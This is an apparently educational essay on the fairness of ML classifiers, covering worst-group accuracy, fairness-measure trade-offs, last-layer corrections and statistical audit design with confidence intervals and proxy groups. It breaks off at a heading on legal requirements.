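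Having true sensitive attributes for only a few people limits how far a developer can reduce unfairness. In an experiment on the Adult income dataset, *Group Fairness with Uncertainty in Sensitive Attributes* (2023) compared a model trained with everyone's sensitive attribute to one trained with fewer than 1% of them. Both had the same kind of fairness constraint, but the second model's unfairness stayed above a certain level however strict the constraint was.

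### What worst-group accuracy implies about other measures

Suppose the developer has chosen a model and knows its worst-group accuracy $w$ exactly. The accuracies of all four groups then lie between $w$ and 1, so the equalized odds gap is at most $1-w$. A worst-group accuracy of 85%, which would be good on CelebA, therefore allows a gap of 15 points. For example, the model could recognise every blond woman and miss 15% of the blond men.

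Demographic parity behaves quite differently. Let $p_1$ be the share of women who are blond and $p_0$ the smaller share of men. The model calls at least $w p_1$ of the women "blond", and at most $p_0 + (1-p_0)(1-w)$ of the men. Subtracting these gives

$$\text{demographic parity gap} \;\ge\; w\,(1 + p_1 - p_0) - 1$$

In CelebA's training set, $p_1 - p_0$ is about 0.22, so every classifier with a worst-group accuracy above 82% on it violates demographic parity. At 90% the gap is at least 10 points, and for a perfect classifier it is 22. Improving the worst group can make a model look less fair by this measure because demographic parity does not depend on the true classes, as *On Formalizing Fairness in Prediction with Machine Learning* (2017) points out.

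Some measures still differ between groups when error rates are equal. Suppose a classifier is 90% accurate in each of the four groups of the invented test set, so equalized odds holds exactly.

| | Women | Men |
|---|---|---|
| Blond people it calls "blond" | 1,260 | 90 |
| Other people it calls "blond" | 440 | 410 |
| Share of its "blond" answers that are right | 74% | 18% |
| "Blond" answers for each blond person | 1.2 | 5.0 |

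A "blond" answer is much less reliable for a man than for a woman, because blond men are rare. In a medical test, the same effect could mean many more false alarms per true case in one group than in the other. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, proves that when the predicted condition is more common in one group, at most one of three things can be equal across groups: the error rates for each true class, the reliability of each answer, or the number of positive answers per true case. The only exceptions are perfect predictors and those that always give the same answer. A developer therefore has to decide which kind of equality matters for the application, even when worst-group accuracy is high.

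### Adding a fairness constraint

If equalized odds is the goal, the second stage can aim at it directly. Mao, Deng and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Layer Fairness Fine-tuning is Simple and Effective for Neural Networks*, fitted new heads to a ResNet-18 by minimising

$$\text{loss} + \alpha\,(\text{fpr} + \text{fnr})$$

where fpr and fnr measure the differences between men and women in false positives and false negatives, and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. This needs gender labels for the retraining data, so it is not a two-stage correction, but it shows what a last layer can achieve when the objective names the measure of fairness. The table gives the equalized odds gap on CelebA in percentage points, averaged over 20 runs.

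| Method | Gap in training | Gap on the test set | Weighted test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole network with penalty | 0.0 | 49.9 | 91.4% |
| New head | 30.8 | 32.7 | 91.3% |
| New head, balanced groups | 10.0 | 20.7 | 90.8% |
| New head with penalty | 17.7 | 15.3 | 90.1% |
| New head, balanced groups and penalty | 3.1 | 10.7 | 89.2% |

The whole network satisfied the constraint perfectly on its training data but still had a gap of 50 points on new photographs. A network that fits every training example makes no errors on that data, so its error rates there can't differ between groups. A head has far fewer parameters to adjust, so its fairness carries over better to new data, but even the best version had a test gap more than three times its training gap. A model that meets a fairness constraint in training therefore still needs to have its fairness measured on new data.

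Balancing and the penalty work better together than separately, and the form of the penalty suggests one reason. In Mao and colleagues' formula, fnr compares the share of all men whom the model wrongly calls "not blond" with the corresponding share of all women. In CelebA's training set, a model that missed every blond man and 8% of the blond women would incur almost no fnr penalty, because it would misclassify about 2% of all men and about 2% of all women in this way. When the groups are balanced, half of each gender is blond, and the penalty becomes proportional to the gap in error rates.

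Mao and colleagues chose their settings by accuracy minus the fairness gap, a score that again requires group labels. Their balanced set has 1,569 photographs per group, exactly the number of photographs of blond men in CelebA's training and validation sets combined. If they tuned on the standard validation set, the head had already been trained on every photograph of a blond man in it. The test set was separate, so the test results remain valid, but the tuning may have been less reliable than it appeared.

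The size of the gap in their results also depends heavily on the measure. The plain new head had an equalized odds gap of 33 points, but the overall error rates for men and women differed by only 4 points. Blond men make up 2% of the men in the test set, so even a very high error rate among them barely affects men's overall error rate. When Mao and colleagues instead trained for the worst group, with balanced data, that group's accuracy was 80.3%. By the bound above, the gap could still be almost 20 points at that accuracy.

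### Merged groups and several attributes

Worst-group accuracy covers only the groups on the developer's list. The four-group version of CivilComments, for example, merges eight identities, such as "Muslim", "black" and "female", into one attribute. Suppose a model is correct on a share $A$ of such a merged group, and one identity makes up a share $s$ of it. If all the errors fall on that identity, its accuracy is

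$$\max\!\left(0,\; 1 - \frac{1-A}{s}\right)$$

With $A = 80\%$, the model could misclassify every comment in a subgroup that makes up as much as a fifth of the merged group. CivilComments has 8,769 toxic test comments that mention an identity. A score of 80% on them means about 1,750 errors, and the score would be the same whether these were spread evenly or concentrated on one religion.

Checking one attribute at a time can also miss disparities between subgroups. If a model is 100% accurate for young men and older women but 60% accurate for older men and young women, and the four groups are the same size, its accuracy is 80% for men, women, young people and older people.

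Listing every combination of class and attributes soon becomes impossible. With two classes and $k$ yes-or-no attributes, there are $2^{k+1}$ groups. CelebA labels about 200,000 photographs with 40 attributes. Using one as the class and the other 39 as attributes gives about a trillion groups.

Correcting for one attribute can make a model rely more on another. Li, Evtimov and colleagues (2023), in *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma*, built image benchmarks with several shortcuts at once, such as the background and an object that often appears beside the main one. They found that even methods designed to combat shortcuts tended to reduce reliance on one and increase it on another. Mao and colleagues cite earlier evidence that fitting a flexible network to a fairness criterion for one sensitive attribute can likewise harm fairness for a different one. In the two-attribute example, an extreme case, worst-group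 accuracy for one attribute fell to zero, but a developer who measured only the attribute that gained would have recorded a success.

Delzer and Bender's study shows how easily such attributes go unnoticed. When they used SpRAy to look for gender in their Blond dataset, it often grouped the photographs by background colour. In Camelyon17, it found a black bar that covered part of some images and happened to appear in only one class. The researchers had not planned either attribute and had no labels for measuring the model's accuracy on the resulting groups.

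### Why someone has to name the groups

The list of groups is needed because almost no useful model can be fair to every possible group. When fairness is measured by worst-group accuracy, any model that makes mistakes is unfair to some group, because the people it misclassifies form a group on which its accuracy is zero.

*A Near-Optimal Algorithm for Debiasing Trained Machine Learning Models* (Alabdulmohsin and Lucic, 2021) proves a less obvious version for demographic parity. In an example with 400 people, each row of the table has 100.

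| People | Model's answer | Subgroup |
|---|---|---|
| 100 men | Positive | A |
| 100 men | Negative | B |
| 100 women | Positive | B |
| 100 women | Negative | A |

Overall, half of the men and half of the women get a positive answer, so demographic parity holds. In subgroup A, however, every man gets a positive answer and no woman does, and in subgroup B it is the other way round.

Their theorem shows that a division like this always exists, except in two cases. Let $h(x)$ be the model's answer, 0 or 1, and let $\gamma(x)$ be the probability that a person with input $x$ is a man, with average $\bar\gamma$. Then some division of the people into two subgroups makes the average strength of the link between answer and gender within them, measured by the absolute covariance, at least

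$$\tfrac12\; \mathbb{E}\,|\gamma(x) - \bar\gamma| \;\cdot\; \min\big(\mathbb{E}[h],\, 1-\mathbb{E}[h]\big)$$

This is zero only if the input contains no information about gender or the model gives nearly everyone the same answer. Alabdulmohsin and Lucic conclude that the subgroups have to be known in advance.

The theorem's weakness as an argument about practice is that its proof builds the subgroups from the model's own answers. No one would think to protect a group such as "men the model accepts and women it rejects". The theorem therefore does not rule out a guarantee for a limited family of groups, such as all those definable by gender, age and skin colour, though someone would still have to choose that family.

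A guarantee for demographic parity is possible once the groups are named. The same paper presents a method that adjusts a finished model's answers separately for each group, with a bound on the gap that remains for new people. For two groups, a sample of 20,000 and a 5% chance of failure, the bound is about 29 points. In practice the method did far better. For predicting which celebrities the annotators considered attractive, it reduced the gap between men and women from 43 points to 1, although accuracy fell from 77.8% to 71.3%.

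### New populations

All these scores apply to the population the test data came from. If only the group proportions change, worst-group accuracy and the equalized odds gap stay the same, but the reliability of a positive answer changes because it depends on how common the condition is.

At a new hospital, the images within each group are likely to change as well, because scanners and staining methods differ and patients' symptoms may too. Delzer and Bender cite a pneumonia model that had learned to recognise hospital-specific markers on chest X-rays instead of the disease. Their own Camelyon17 training and test images came from only two hospitals, so the gains from deep feature reweighting there don't show whether the method would help at a third.

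Refitting the head for the new population can help. Mao and colleagues took a network trained only on ImageNet and fitted heads to it for CelebA. Balancing the groups and applying the fairness penalty reduced the equalized odds gap from 41 points to 6 and lowered accuracy by 3 points. But they used CelebA photographs with gender labels, so the experiment shows that a developer can establish fairness in a new population with labelled data from it. It does not show that fairness carries over without such data.

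The most direct evidence that fairness often does not carry over to new data comes from *The limits of fair medical imaging AI in real-world generalization* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), which studied models for X-rays, skin images and eye images, including chest X-rays from six datasets around the world. Correcting the models' use of demographic shortcuts closed the fairness gaps on data like the training data, but the models with the best balance of accuracy and fairness on that data were no longer the best on data from elsewhere. The models that remained fairest in new settings were often those whose features contained less information about patients' demographic attributes, and a last-layer correction does not remove that information from the features.

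## How to audit a corrected model, and what the audit proves

An audit measures a finished model's accuracy by group on data not used to train or choose it. The result applies only to that model and one population, but it requires no assumptions about the features, the error set or the weights.

### Setting the terms in advance

Before anyone sees a result, the developer should write down the groups, the measure, the tolerance, the sample size and the rule for deciding. In this example, the model is a hair colour classifier with the usual four groups, the measure is worst-group accuracy, and the tolerance is 80%. The rule must give a model below the tolerance at most a 5% chance of passing.

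Setting the tolerance first matters because a developer who sets it afterwards can always choose one that the model meets. An application that requires similar error rates across groups also needs a limit on the gap between those rates.

### Drawing the sample

The audit sample should come from the people the model will be used on. In *P2NIA*, Garcia Bourrée, Lautraite and colleagues (2025) trained a model on Californian data to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000, then measured its demographic parity gap between men and women using data from other US states. The true gap in California was 1 point, but the estimates were off by about 13 points on average. Outside auditors often cannot sample the right population because the company keeps its data private. Garcia Bourrée and colleagues propose that the company release artificial or deliberately noisy records with the model's predictions,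 which protects individuals but requires the auditor to trust the company.

Random sampling is wasteful when a group is rare. If blond men make up 1% of the photographs, an auditor who wants 738 of them has to collect about 74,000 photographs. Sampling each group separately is more efficient, and it keeps the estimates of each group's accuracy unbiased as long as the draw within each group is random. The auditor then has to weight the groups by their true shares to calculate average accuracy. The calculations below also assume independent examples. Ten photographs of one man are not independent, so they carry less information than photographs of ten men.

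### From counts to intervals

Suppose the model classifies 45 of 50 blond men correctly. The exact 95% interval for its true accuracy runs from about 78% to 97%. If its true accuracy were at the lower end, the model would have a 2.5% chance of getting 45 or more right, and at the upper end it would have a 2.5% chance of getting 45 or fewer right.

To plan the sample size, an auditor can use Hoeffding's inequality, which Taufiq, Ton and Liu (2024), in *Achievable Fairness on Your Data With Utility Guarantees*, apply to the accuracy of a finished classifier. The measured accuracy is within $\varepsilon$ of the true one, with probability at least $1-\delta$, if the number of examples is at least

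$$n = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

For a margin of 5 percentage points and 95% confidence, $n$ is 738. If the intervals for four groups must all hold together with 95% confidence, each can have only a 1.25% chance of failure, and the formula then gives 1,016 examples per group.

These numbers are conservative because the inequality holds whatever the true accuracy is. Near 90% accuracy, where results vary less, about 140 examples give a margin of 5 points. But even the standard benchmarks are small by this measure. CelebA's test set has 180 blond men. If a model classified 159 of them correctly (88.3%), the exact confidence interval for its accuracy on this group would run from about 83% to 93%.

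Taufiq and colleagues show that sampling error can mislead an auditor. They measured the trade-off between accuracy and fairness for the same model on two random test samples from COMPAS, a dataset about criminal defendants. For accuracies between 62% and 66%, the model looked clearly less fair on one sample than on the other. An auditor comparing two models without confidence intervals could easily have attributed such a difference to the training method.

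### Deciding

To decide whether a model's accuracy on a group meets a minimum, the auditor needs only the lower end of the interval. Suppose the minimum is 80%. A model whose true accuracy is 80% has a 4.8% chance of getting at least 45 of 50 examples right, so the auditor can set the pass mark at 45. With 200 examples, the corresponding mark is 170.

| True accuracy on the group | Chance of passing, 50 examples | Chance of passing, 200 examples |
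|---|---|---|
| 80% | 5% | 4% |
| 85% | 22% | 55% |
| 90% | 62% | 99% |
| 95% | 96% | Almost 100% |

If the model has to pass in every group, the auditor does not need to divide the 5% among the groups. A model that falls short in some group can pass the audit only by passing in that group, which happens at most 5% of the time. But requiring a pass in every group also makes good models more likely to fail. A model with 90% accuracy in all four groups would pass the whole audit only 14% of the time with 50 examples per group, compared with about 96% with 200.

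A model that does not pass may still be fair. With 50 examples, 34 or fewer correct answers would be good evidence that the accuracy is below 80%, while 35 to 44 would be inconclusive. The plan should cover inconclusive results, for example by keeping the old model in use while the auditor collects a larger, entirely new sample.

The auditor should also run the uncorrected model on the same examples, since the correction may have made things worse. Only the examples on which the two models disagree matter. Suppose that among 200 blond men, the correction fixes 30 errors and introduces 10 new ones. Accuracy rises by 10 percentage points, and if the two models were equally good, a split at least this favourable would occur about 0.1% of the time. The comparison has to cover every group, because a new head can help one group and harm another, as it did in the skin lesion study.

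### Testing again on the same data

The 5% limit applies to one model tested once. Repeated tests on the same photographs tend to select heads that do well by chance, as does a long search on a small validation set. Suppose a developer tests 20 heads on the same 50 photographs, and each head's true accuracy on blond men is just under 80%. If the heads' errors are independent, the chance that at least one passes is 63%.

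Dividing the 5% among 20 planned attempts would solve the problem, but it would raise the pass mark to 48 out of 50, which a model with 90% accuracy reaches only 11% of the time. This approach also works only if the developer learns nothing from a failed attempt except that it failed. If the developer looks at the misclassified photographs and adjusts the head to suit them, the audit data have become training data. Using fresh data for each attempt is usually better.

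In *Fair Representation Learning with Controllable High Confidence Guarantees via Adversarial Inference*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025) tuned several fairness methods so that the models met a limit on the demographic parity gap in validation data. Four of these methods still exceeded the limit on new test data in a large share of the runs.

### Releasing a model only if it passes

An audit can become the last step of the training procedure. *On Ensuring that Intelligent Machines Are Well-Behaved* (2017) introduced this idea under the name "Seldonian algorithms". Such an algorithm can return "No Solution Found" when the data are insufficient to show that a model meets the requirements, and the developer can then keep the existing model.

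For a two-stage correction, the procedure would be as follows.

1. Set aside a random part of the data with class and group labels.
2. Use the rest to produce one corrected model, by any method.
3. Test this model once on the part set aside.
4. Release it if every group passes, and otherwise return "No Solution Found".

If each group's test has an error probability of at most $\delta$, then for every distribution

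$$\Pr\big[\text{the procedure releases a model with } \min_g A_g(f) < \tau\big] \;\le\; \delta$$

The proof needs only the argument already given for several groups. The candidate does not depend on the test data, so if its accuracy on some group is below $\tau$, it has at most a $\delta$ chance of passing that group's test. This bound holds regardless of how the first stage chose its examples or whether the frozen features were adequate.

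This gives the correction a guarantee it otherwise lacks, but a limited one, because the procedure is allowed to return no model. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022) notes that an algorithm could satisfy such a condition trivially by never returning a model. It therefore adds a second requirement, consistency: if a useful fair model exists, the chance of returning a fair one approaches 100% as the data grows. A two-stage correction with a final test does not meet this requirement in general. In the two-attribute example with $X_1$ protected, the test would keep rejecting the corrected head no matter how much data there was, even though a rule with 85% accuracy in every group exists.

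The 5% limits the share of inadequate models that pass the audit. The share of passing models that are inadequate can be much larger. Suppose a company tests 100 models on one group, with 50 examples each, and 90 of the models have an accuracy just below 80% while the other ten have an accuracy of 95%. About four of the 90 will pass, along with nearly all of the ten, so about 30% of the passing models will fall short of the tolerance.

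Luo and colleagues apply the same design to features. Their method learns features from the data and then trains an adversary, a second model that tries to predict the protected attribute from them. The final test puts an upper bound on the demographic parity gap of the adversary's predictions. If no other adversary would produce a larger gap, the bound holds for every later model that uses those features, including every new head. In experiments on three datasets, the method met its target of keeping the gap within the chosen limit in at least 90% of runs. It also returned a solution in at least 90% of runs.

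Luo and colleagues' guarantee depends on independent samples, nearly normally distributed estimates and an optimal adversary, which the method can only approximate by training one. Each experiment had 20 runs, and even 20 successes would be compatible with a failure rate of up to 14%. The normal approximation is a particular concern for small groups. If a model classified all 50 blond men correctly, the t-test they use would give an interval of zero width at 100%, while the exact lower bound at 95% confidence is 94%.

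### Alternating audit and correction

Multiaccuracy methods use the audit's findings to improve the model, then audit again. Let $f(x)$ be the model's probability for the positive class and $y(x)$ the true class, 0 or 1. In the definition used by Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018), in *Multiaccuracy*, a model is multiaccurate if

$$\mathbb{E}\big[c(x)\,(f(x)-y(x))\big] \le \alpha \qquad \text{for every } c \in \mathcal{C}$$

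Each $c$ is a function with values between $-1$ and $1$ that picks out some part of the population. If $c$ is 1 for women and 0 for everyone else, the condition limits how far the model overestimates the positive class among women, and $-c$ does the same for underestimates. The set $\mathcal{C}$ can contain all patterns that a simple learning algorithm can find, so nobody has to list the groups.

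The algorithm, Multiaccuracy Boost, needs only the original model's outputs.

1. Divide the inputs according to the original model's answer.
2. On a fresh labelled sample, train a simple auditor $h$ to predict the error $f(x)-y(x)$, both for the whole sample and for each part.
3. Stop if the strongest link between $h$ and the error is at most $\alpha$.
4. Otherwise lower $f(x)$ where $h$ is positive and raise it where $h$ is negative, then return to step 2.

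Kim and colleagues prove that the process stops after a number of rounds proportional to $1/\alpha^2$. The total number of examples grows roughly like $d/\alpha^4$, where $d$ measures the complexity of $\mathcal{C}$. They also prove a "do-no-harm" result. If the auditor can pick out a group that makes up at least a fraction $\gamma$ of the population, and $\alpha \le \beta\gamma$, that group's final error rate is at most three times its original rate, plus $4\beta$.

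These results are weak for small groups. If blond men make up 1% of the population and $\beta$ is 5 points, $\alpha$ can be at most 0.0005, and $1/\alpha^4$ is 16 trillion. Even then, the theorem would allow an error rate of 2% to rise to 26%. Kim and colleagues call their bound very pessimistic, and the method worked with far less data in practice.

They tested it on a network trained on CelebA to classify gender. The network was 98.4% accurate on CelebA but did much worse on some groups in two other face datasets, LFW+a and PPB. The table gives error rates, with a strong alternative in the last column.

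| Group | Original network | Multiaccuracy Boost | Retraining the last two layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women, LFW+a | 23.1% | 11.3% | 11.2% |
| Men, LFW+a | 0.7% | 3.2% | 1.9% |
| Darker-skinned women, PPB | 39.8% | 12.5% | 6.8% |
| Darker-skinned men, PPB | 1.0% | 2.9% | 1.9% |

The auditor had no labels for race or skin colour, and for PPB it had only 855 images. The women's error rates fell sharply, while the men's rose but stayed low. Retraining did better than Multiaccuracy Boost on PPB, but the test set has only about 88 darker-skinned women, so the difference between the two methods is about five people. With very small audit sets, Multiaccuracy Boost sometimes did better than retraining.

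Multiaccuracy concerns average bias, so a multiaccurate model can still be inaccurate on a group. If half of a group is blond and the model gives everyone in it a probability of 50%, its predictions for the group are unbiased but don't distinguish the blond members from the others. They become accurate only if $\mathcal{C}$ also contains patterns that separate the two. A developer who wants a bound on worst-group accuracy therefore still has to test the finished model on separate data with group labels.

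The auditor can also help identify groups to include in that test. On PPB, the images with the largest predicted errors were all of women in the first round and all of darker-skinned women in the second round. A person looking at these images could recognise a group that nobody had thought to list.

### When group labels are missing

Many organisations do not record attributes such as race, and some are not allowed to, so they often estimate them from a proxy such as a person's surname and address. In *Fairness Under Unawareness*, Chen, Kallus and colleagues (2018) use two imaginary lenders to show how this can distort an audit. The lenders serve two neighbourhoods of 100 people each. Group A makes up 70% of the richer neighbourhood and 30% of the poorer one, and everyone else belongs to group B. The first lender approves everyone in the richer neighbourhood and nobody in the poorer one.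 The second approves 70% of group A and 80% of group B in the richer neighbourhood, and 20% of group A and 30% of group B in the poorer one.

An auditor who knows only where people live could assign everyone to the majority group of their neighbourhood. Chen and colleagues propose a better method, which counts each person in the richer neighbourhood as 70% A and 30% B, and each person in the poorer one as 30% A and 70% B. The table shows group A's approval rate minus group B's, in percentage points.

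| | First lender | Second lender |
|---|---|---|
| True gap | 40 | 10 |
| Everyone assigned to the majority group | 100 | 46 |
| Everyone counted in proportion | 40 | 18 |
| All gaps compatible with the data | 40 | −14 to 94 |

Proportional counting is correct for the first lender because approval there does not depend on group membership once the neighbourhood is known. At the second lender it still does, and the estimate is almost twice the true gap. On real mortgage data, Chen and colleagues found that assigning each person to a single group generally exaggerated the gap, by an amount that depended strongly on the assignment threshold, while proportional counting tended to understate it.

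The last row of the table follows from counting. The second lender approves 73 people in the richer neighbourhood, of whom between 43 and 70 could belong to group A, and 27 in the poorer one, any number of whom could. Group A's approval rate could therefore be anything from 43% to 97%, with the rest of the 100 approvals going to group B. Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, prove that proxies leave this kind of ambiguity except under unrealistically strong conditions. They recommend that auditors report the whole range of possible gaps, and they provide methods for computing it. An auditor can conclude that a gap exists if the range excludes zero, but should not draw a conclusion from a wide range. Better proxies or additional assumptions can narrow the range.

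Sometimes the auditor knows only how often the proxy is wrong. Bharti, Clemens-Sewall and colleagues (2025), in *Multiaccuracy and Multicalibration via Proxy Groups*, derive bounds for this case. Let $g$ be a group, $\hat g$ its proxy, $\text{err}(\hat g)$ the share of people whom the proxy misplaces, and $\text{MSE}(f)$ the model's mean squared error. Then

$$\text{bias}(f, g) \;\le\; \text{bias}(f, \hat g) + \min\Big(\text{err}(\hat g),\; \sqrt{\text{MSE}(f)\cdot\text{err}(\hat g)}\Big)$$

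where the bias is the absolute value of the average in the definition of multiaccuracy, with $c = g$. The same bound holds for multicalibration, a stricter condition that checks the bias separately at each level of predicted probability.

One test of the bounds used chest X-rays with 14 groups defined by sex and race, and proxies learned from the images. For a decision tree on features from a pretrained network, the upper bound on multicalibration error was 0.42. Adjusting the model to be multicalibrated for the proxy groups lowered this bound to 0.13. A linear model on the same features had a bound of about 0.11 without adjustment.

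These figures are less reassuring for small groups than they seem. The measure averages over the whole population and counts people outside the group as zero, so it can never exceed 0.05 for a group that makes up 5% of patients. A bound of 0.13 therefore gives no information about such a group. A similar calculation for accuracy would have to divide the proxy's error by the group's share of the population. If blond men are 1% of the people and the proxy misplaces 2% of them all, it could have misplaced every blond man, so the auditor learns nothing certain about blond men.

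Diana, Gill and colleagues (2022), in *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness*, design the proxy for the audit itself. If $z$ is 1 for members of a group and 0 for everyone else, the model's error rate in the group is

$$\frac{\mathbb{E}\big[z \cdot \mathbf{1}[h(x) \ne y]\big]}{\mathbb{E}[z]}$$

where $\mathbf{1}[h(x) \ne y]$ is 1 for each error and 0 otherwise. A proxy $\hat z(x)$ can replace $z$ if the fraction stays nearly the same for every model $h$ that a developer might use. The proxy need not identify individuals well for this. Conversely, a proxy trained only to identify them as accurately as possible can still bias an audit substantially, as Diana and colleagues note from earlier work.

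Someone with access to true group labels must first train such a proxy on data from the same population, and for a limited set of models and tasks. Linear heads on fixed features are a fairly small set, so the approach might suit last-layer corrections. The proof that a perfect proxy exists also assumes that group membership carries no further information about the true class once the input is known. This assumption would fail if, for example, annotators judged the same hair differently on men and women.

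The alternative is to ask only the people in the audit sample for their group labels. Fifty to a few hundred people per group are enough for a useful test. If they are volunteers, the main risk is that those who agree differ from those who refuse.

### Auditing a model that will change

An audit covers only the version the auditor tested. After an update, the auditor can repeat the audit with fresh data, which takes 738 examples per group for a margin of 5 points. Ajarra and Basu (2026), in *Auditing Fairness under Model Updates*, investigated whether one audit could also cover future versions. In their setting, the auditor knows the set of models from which the owner will choose the next one. "Weak" auditing means finding one model in this set whose demographic parity gap matches the current model's as closely as possible, and "strong" auditing means finding all the models that match it.

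The sample size needed depends on a quantity called the SP dimension (for statistical parity, another name for demographic parity). It measures how many different patterns of answers across the groups the set of models can produce. For a margin of $\varepsilon$, weak auditing needs at least on the order of $\text{SP}/\varepsilon^2$ examples, and slightly more are enough. The SP dimension is never larger than the VC dimension, the usual measure of how flexible a set of models is. If the VC dimension is infinite, no amount of data is enough.

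Linear heads on 2,048 features have a VC dimension of 2,049, so this kind of audit is possible for them. But if their SP dimension is nearly as large, a margin of 5 points would require on the order of 800,000 examples. That is hundreds of times more than auditing one new head requires, so auditing all heads in advance would be worthwhile only for a model that is updated very often.

In experiments, Ajarra and Basu replaced a simple linear classifier with a neural network or a random forest. With 1,000 labelled examples, their estimate of the demographic parity gap was off by 2.3 points on COMPAS and 0.8 points on a dataset of student performance. These results do not carry over directly to worst-group accuracy.

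### Choosing informative queries

An outside auditor may have to pay for every query or work within a limit set by the model's owner. In the simplest approach, direct estimation, the auditor samples people from each group and compares the average predictions. The number of queries needed does not depend on the model's complexity, but the result is a single figure that does not show where the disparity arises. The auditor can instead reconstruct the model from its answers and examine the copy. This takes more queries for more complex models, and it gives the auditor a working copy of the owner's model.

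*Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (Ajarra and Basu, September 2026) proposes a third approach. Each query consists of one person from each group, and the auditor receives only the differences between the model's predictions for them. The average difference between two groups is the same however the auditor pairs their members, so these differences are enough to measure demographic parity. The auditor learns a model of the differences, called a bias probe, and chooses new queries that the current probe cannot answer. A probe for a lending model might show that the disparity is concentrated among low-income applicants.

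Up to a constant factor, the method needs at most

$$\frac{D + \ln(4/\delta)}{\varepsilon}$$

queries, where $D$ measures the complexity of the possible differences. Direct estimation needs a number proportional to $1/\varepsilon^2$, so probes have the advantage when $D$ is small and the margin is narrow. With $D = 10$ and a margin of 5 points, the expression is about 290. If $D$ is in the thousands, it exceeds 40,000, and direct estimation is likely to be cheaper.

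Ajarra and Basu also consider an owner who falsifies some answers to hide a disparity. A modified version of the method still works if the chance of falsifying any one comparison is below one half, but it needs more queries.

These savings matter less to developers who audit their own models, because they can run a head on as many photographs as they like. Most of their effort goes into finding people from small groups and determining each example's true class.

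### What a passed audit leaves open

A passed audit supports conclusions only about the groups the auditor named, the population they sampled, and the model version they tested. The model may still do badly on other groups, and its results may change in a new population. A small update can also change the results, because refitting the head on new data may shift errors from one group to another while average accuracy stays the same.

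The audit counts an answer as correct if it agrees with the recorded label, so labelling errors distort the results, especially in small groups. The invented test set of 10,000 photographs has 100 blond men and 4,100 men who are not blond. If annotators mistakenly label 1% of the second group "blond", 41 of those men are counted as blond men. A perfect classifier would then appear only 71% accurate on blond men and would fail the audit. An auditor should therefore have a second person check the labels in the smallest groups before calculating anything.

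Errors that the model shares with the annotators instead make it look more accurate than it is. Suppose that annotators label 30% of blond men "not blond", and the model has learned to make exactly the same errors. It then agrees with every label and scores 100% in all four groups, although it recognises only 70% of the blond men. More data with labels from the same source would make the estimate more precise but would not correct it.

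For hair colour, independent annotators with a clear definition could reveal the problem. The problem is harder to detect when the label records a past decision, as in the earlier hiring example. A model that copies managers' low ratings of qualified women can pass an audit against those ratings. The auditor would need a different measure of suitability, such as later job performance, which is available only for people the company hired.

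## How corrected models come to be trusted without an audit

Stromberg and colleagues warn that practitioners might assume a corrected model is fair without auditing it. They name no case of this happening, and the studies of practitioners below concern fairness toolkits, testing and lending programmes, not last-layer corrections. The evidence for the warning is therefore indirect. It suggests why people might trust a corrected model too readily and shows how often organisations and the law leave a model's effects on different groups unmeasured.

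### From a benchmark score to a "fair" model

The NeurIPS paper shows how a score can lead to a broader claim. Its experiments measure worst-group accuracy on four datasets with known groups. But the title calls the corrections "fair", and the introduction describes last-layer retraining as a way to adapt models "with minimal overhead while ensuring fairness". A later passage says developers can use a two-stage correction "to achieve fairness without domain information", meaning without labels for the spurious attribute. The paper states that no such correction can guarantee fairness in the last paragraph of the discussion, so someone who read only the title and introduction could easily believe the opposite.

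The main results also leave out the uncorrected network. With 20% of the labels flipped on Waterbirds, Stromberg and colleagues report a worst-group accuracy of 50.7% for RAD, but readers cannot tell from the table whether that is better or worse than no correction. It was probably worse, since ordinary training reached 64.9% in similar tests by Oh and colleagues.

A company that uses a two-stage correction because it has no group labels can run the algorithm but cannot compute worst-group accuracy. The published benchmark score may then be the only worst-group accuracy figure anyone there sees.

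Developers may also be tempted to skip the audit because it takes more work than the correction. Refitting the last layer takes minutes and uses data the company already has, whereas an audit requires finding and labelling examples from rare groups. A developer with a deadline can refit the layer and postpone the audit indefinitely.

### What practitioners do with fairness tools

Fairness toolkits are software libraries that combine fairness measures with correction algorithms. IBM's AI Fairness 360 has more than 71 measures and 9 algorithms, and Fairlearn, which began at Microsoft, is another such toolkit. In *Exploring How Machine Learning Practitioners (Try To) Use Fairness Toolkits*, Deng, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022) observed 11 practitioners who had met fairness problems at work but had never used a toolkit. Each first built a model to predict which pupils needed tutoring, using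 data on about 650 pupils at Portuguese secondary schools. They then explored both toolkits for half an hour and used one to assess and correct the model, while thinking aloud.

Nine of the 11 assumed that sex was a sensitive attribute. Seven of these nine tried to make the model fair by removing or ignoring sensitive attributes, and none of the seven considered that other attributes might be proxies for them. This approach can also prevent an audit, because a developer who deletes the column for sex from the test data can no longer compare the model's accuracy for boys and girls.

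The toolkits also influenced how participants defined the problem. Seven had planned to predict a number, such as a grade, but five of them switched to classification after noticing that the toolkits supported it better. Most participants copied their code from the tutorials, and only one tried to reason through what the choice of fairness measure or sensitive attribute would imply. Copied code can run without errors and still measure the wrong thing, because its groups and fairness measure were chosen for a different problem.

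The study had only eleven participants, some recruited through personal contacts, and an hour-long session encourages shortcuts. But participants said they would also look for a quick solution in their daily work. In a survey of other practitioners, 14 of the 24 people who answered the relevant question said they would look for the fastest available solution to a fairness problem. A last-layer correction would be a strong candidate. Only five of 31 respondents said their organisation had a defined process for fairness, while 15 said it had none and 11 were unsure. The survey is limited too, because only 21 of the 71 people who started it finished.

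Deng and colleagues also cite a 2019 study in which Holstein and colleagues interviewed and surveyed commercial product teams. The study found many mismatches between the solutions in the research literature and the problems the teams faced.

The mismatch seems to have persisted. *Software Fairness Testing in Practice* (2025) reports interviews with 22 people who worked on AI and machine learning projects. Practitioners found definitions of fairness hard to interpret and apply, and they lacked testing tools suited to industry.

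Such interviews may make practice look better than it is. *Practitioner Insights on Fairness Requirements in the AI Development Life Cycle* (2025), another interview study, acknowledges that volunteers may be more interested in fairness than their colleagues and may overstate what they do about it. Its participants mostly worked in teams of 4 to 12 people, so its results may not apply to large companies with dedicated staff.

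Lending may be different. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) examines what its title calls the longest-running algorithmic fairness programmes, through interviews with 35 people connected to US financial services, including engineers, lawyers, regulators and people from outside firms. When people in these roles ask to see results by group, a developer can presumably rely less on a published benchmark.

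### What three laws require
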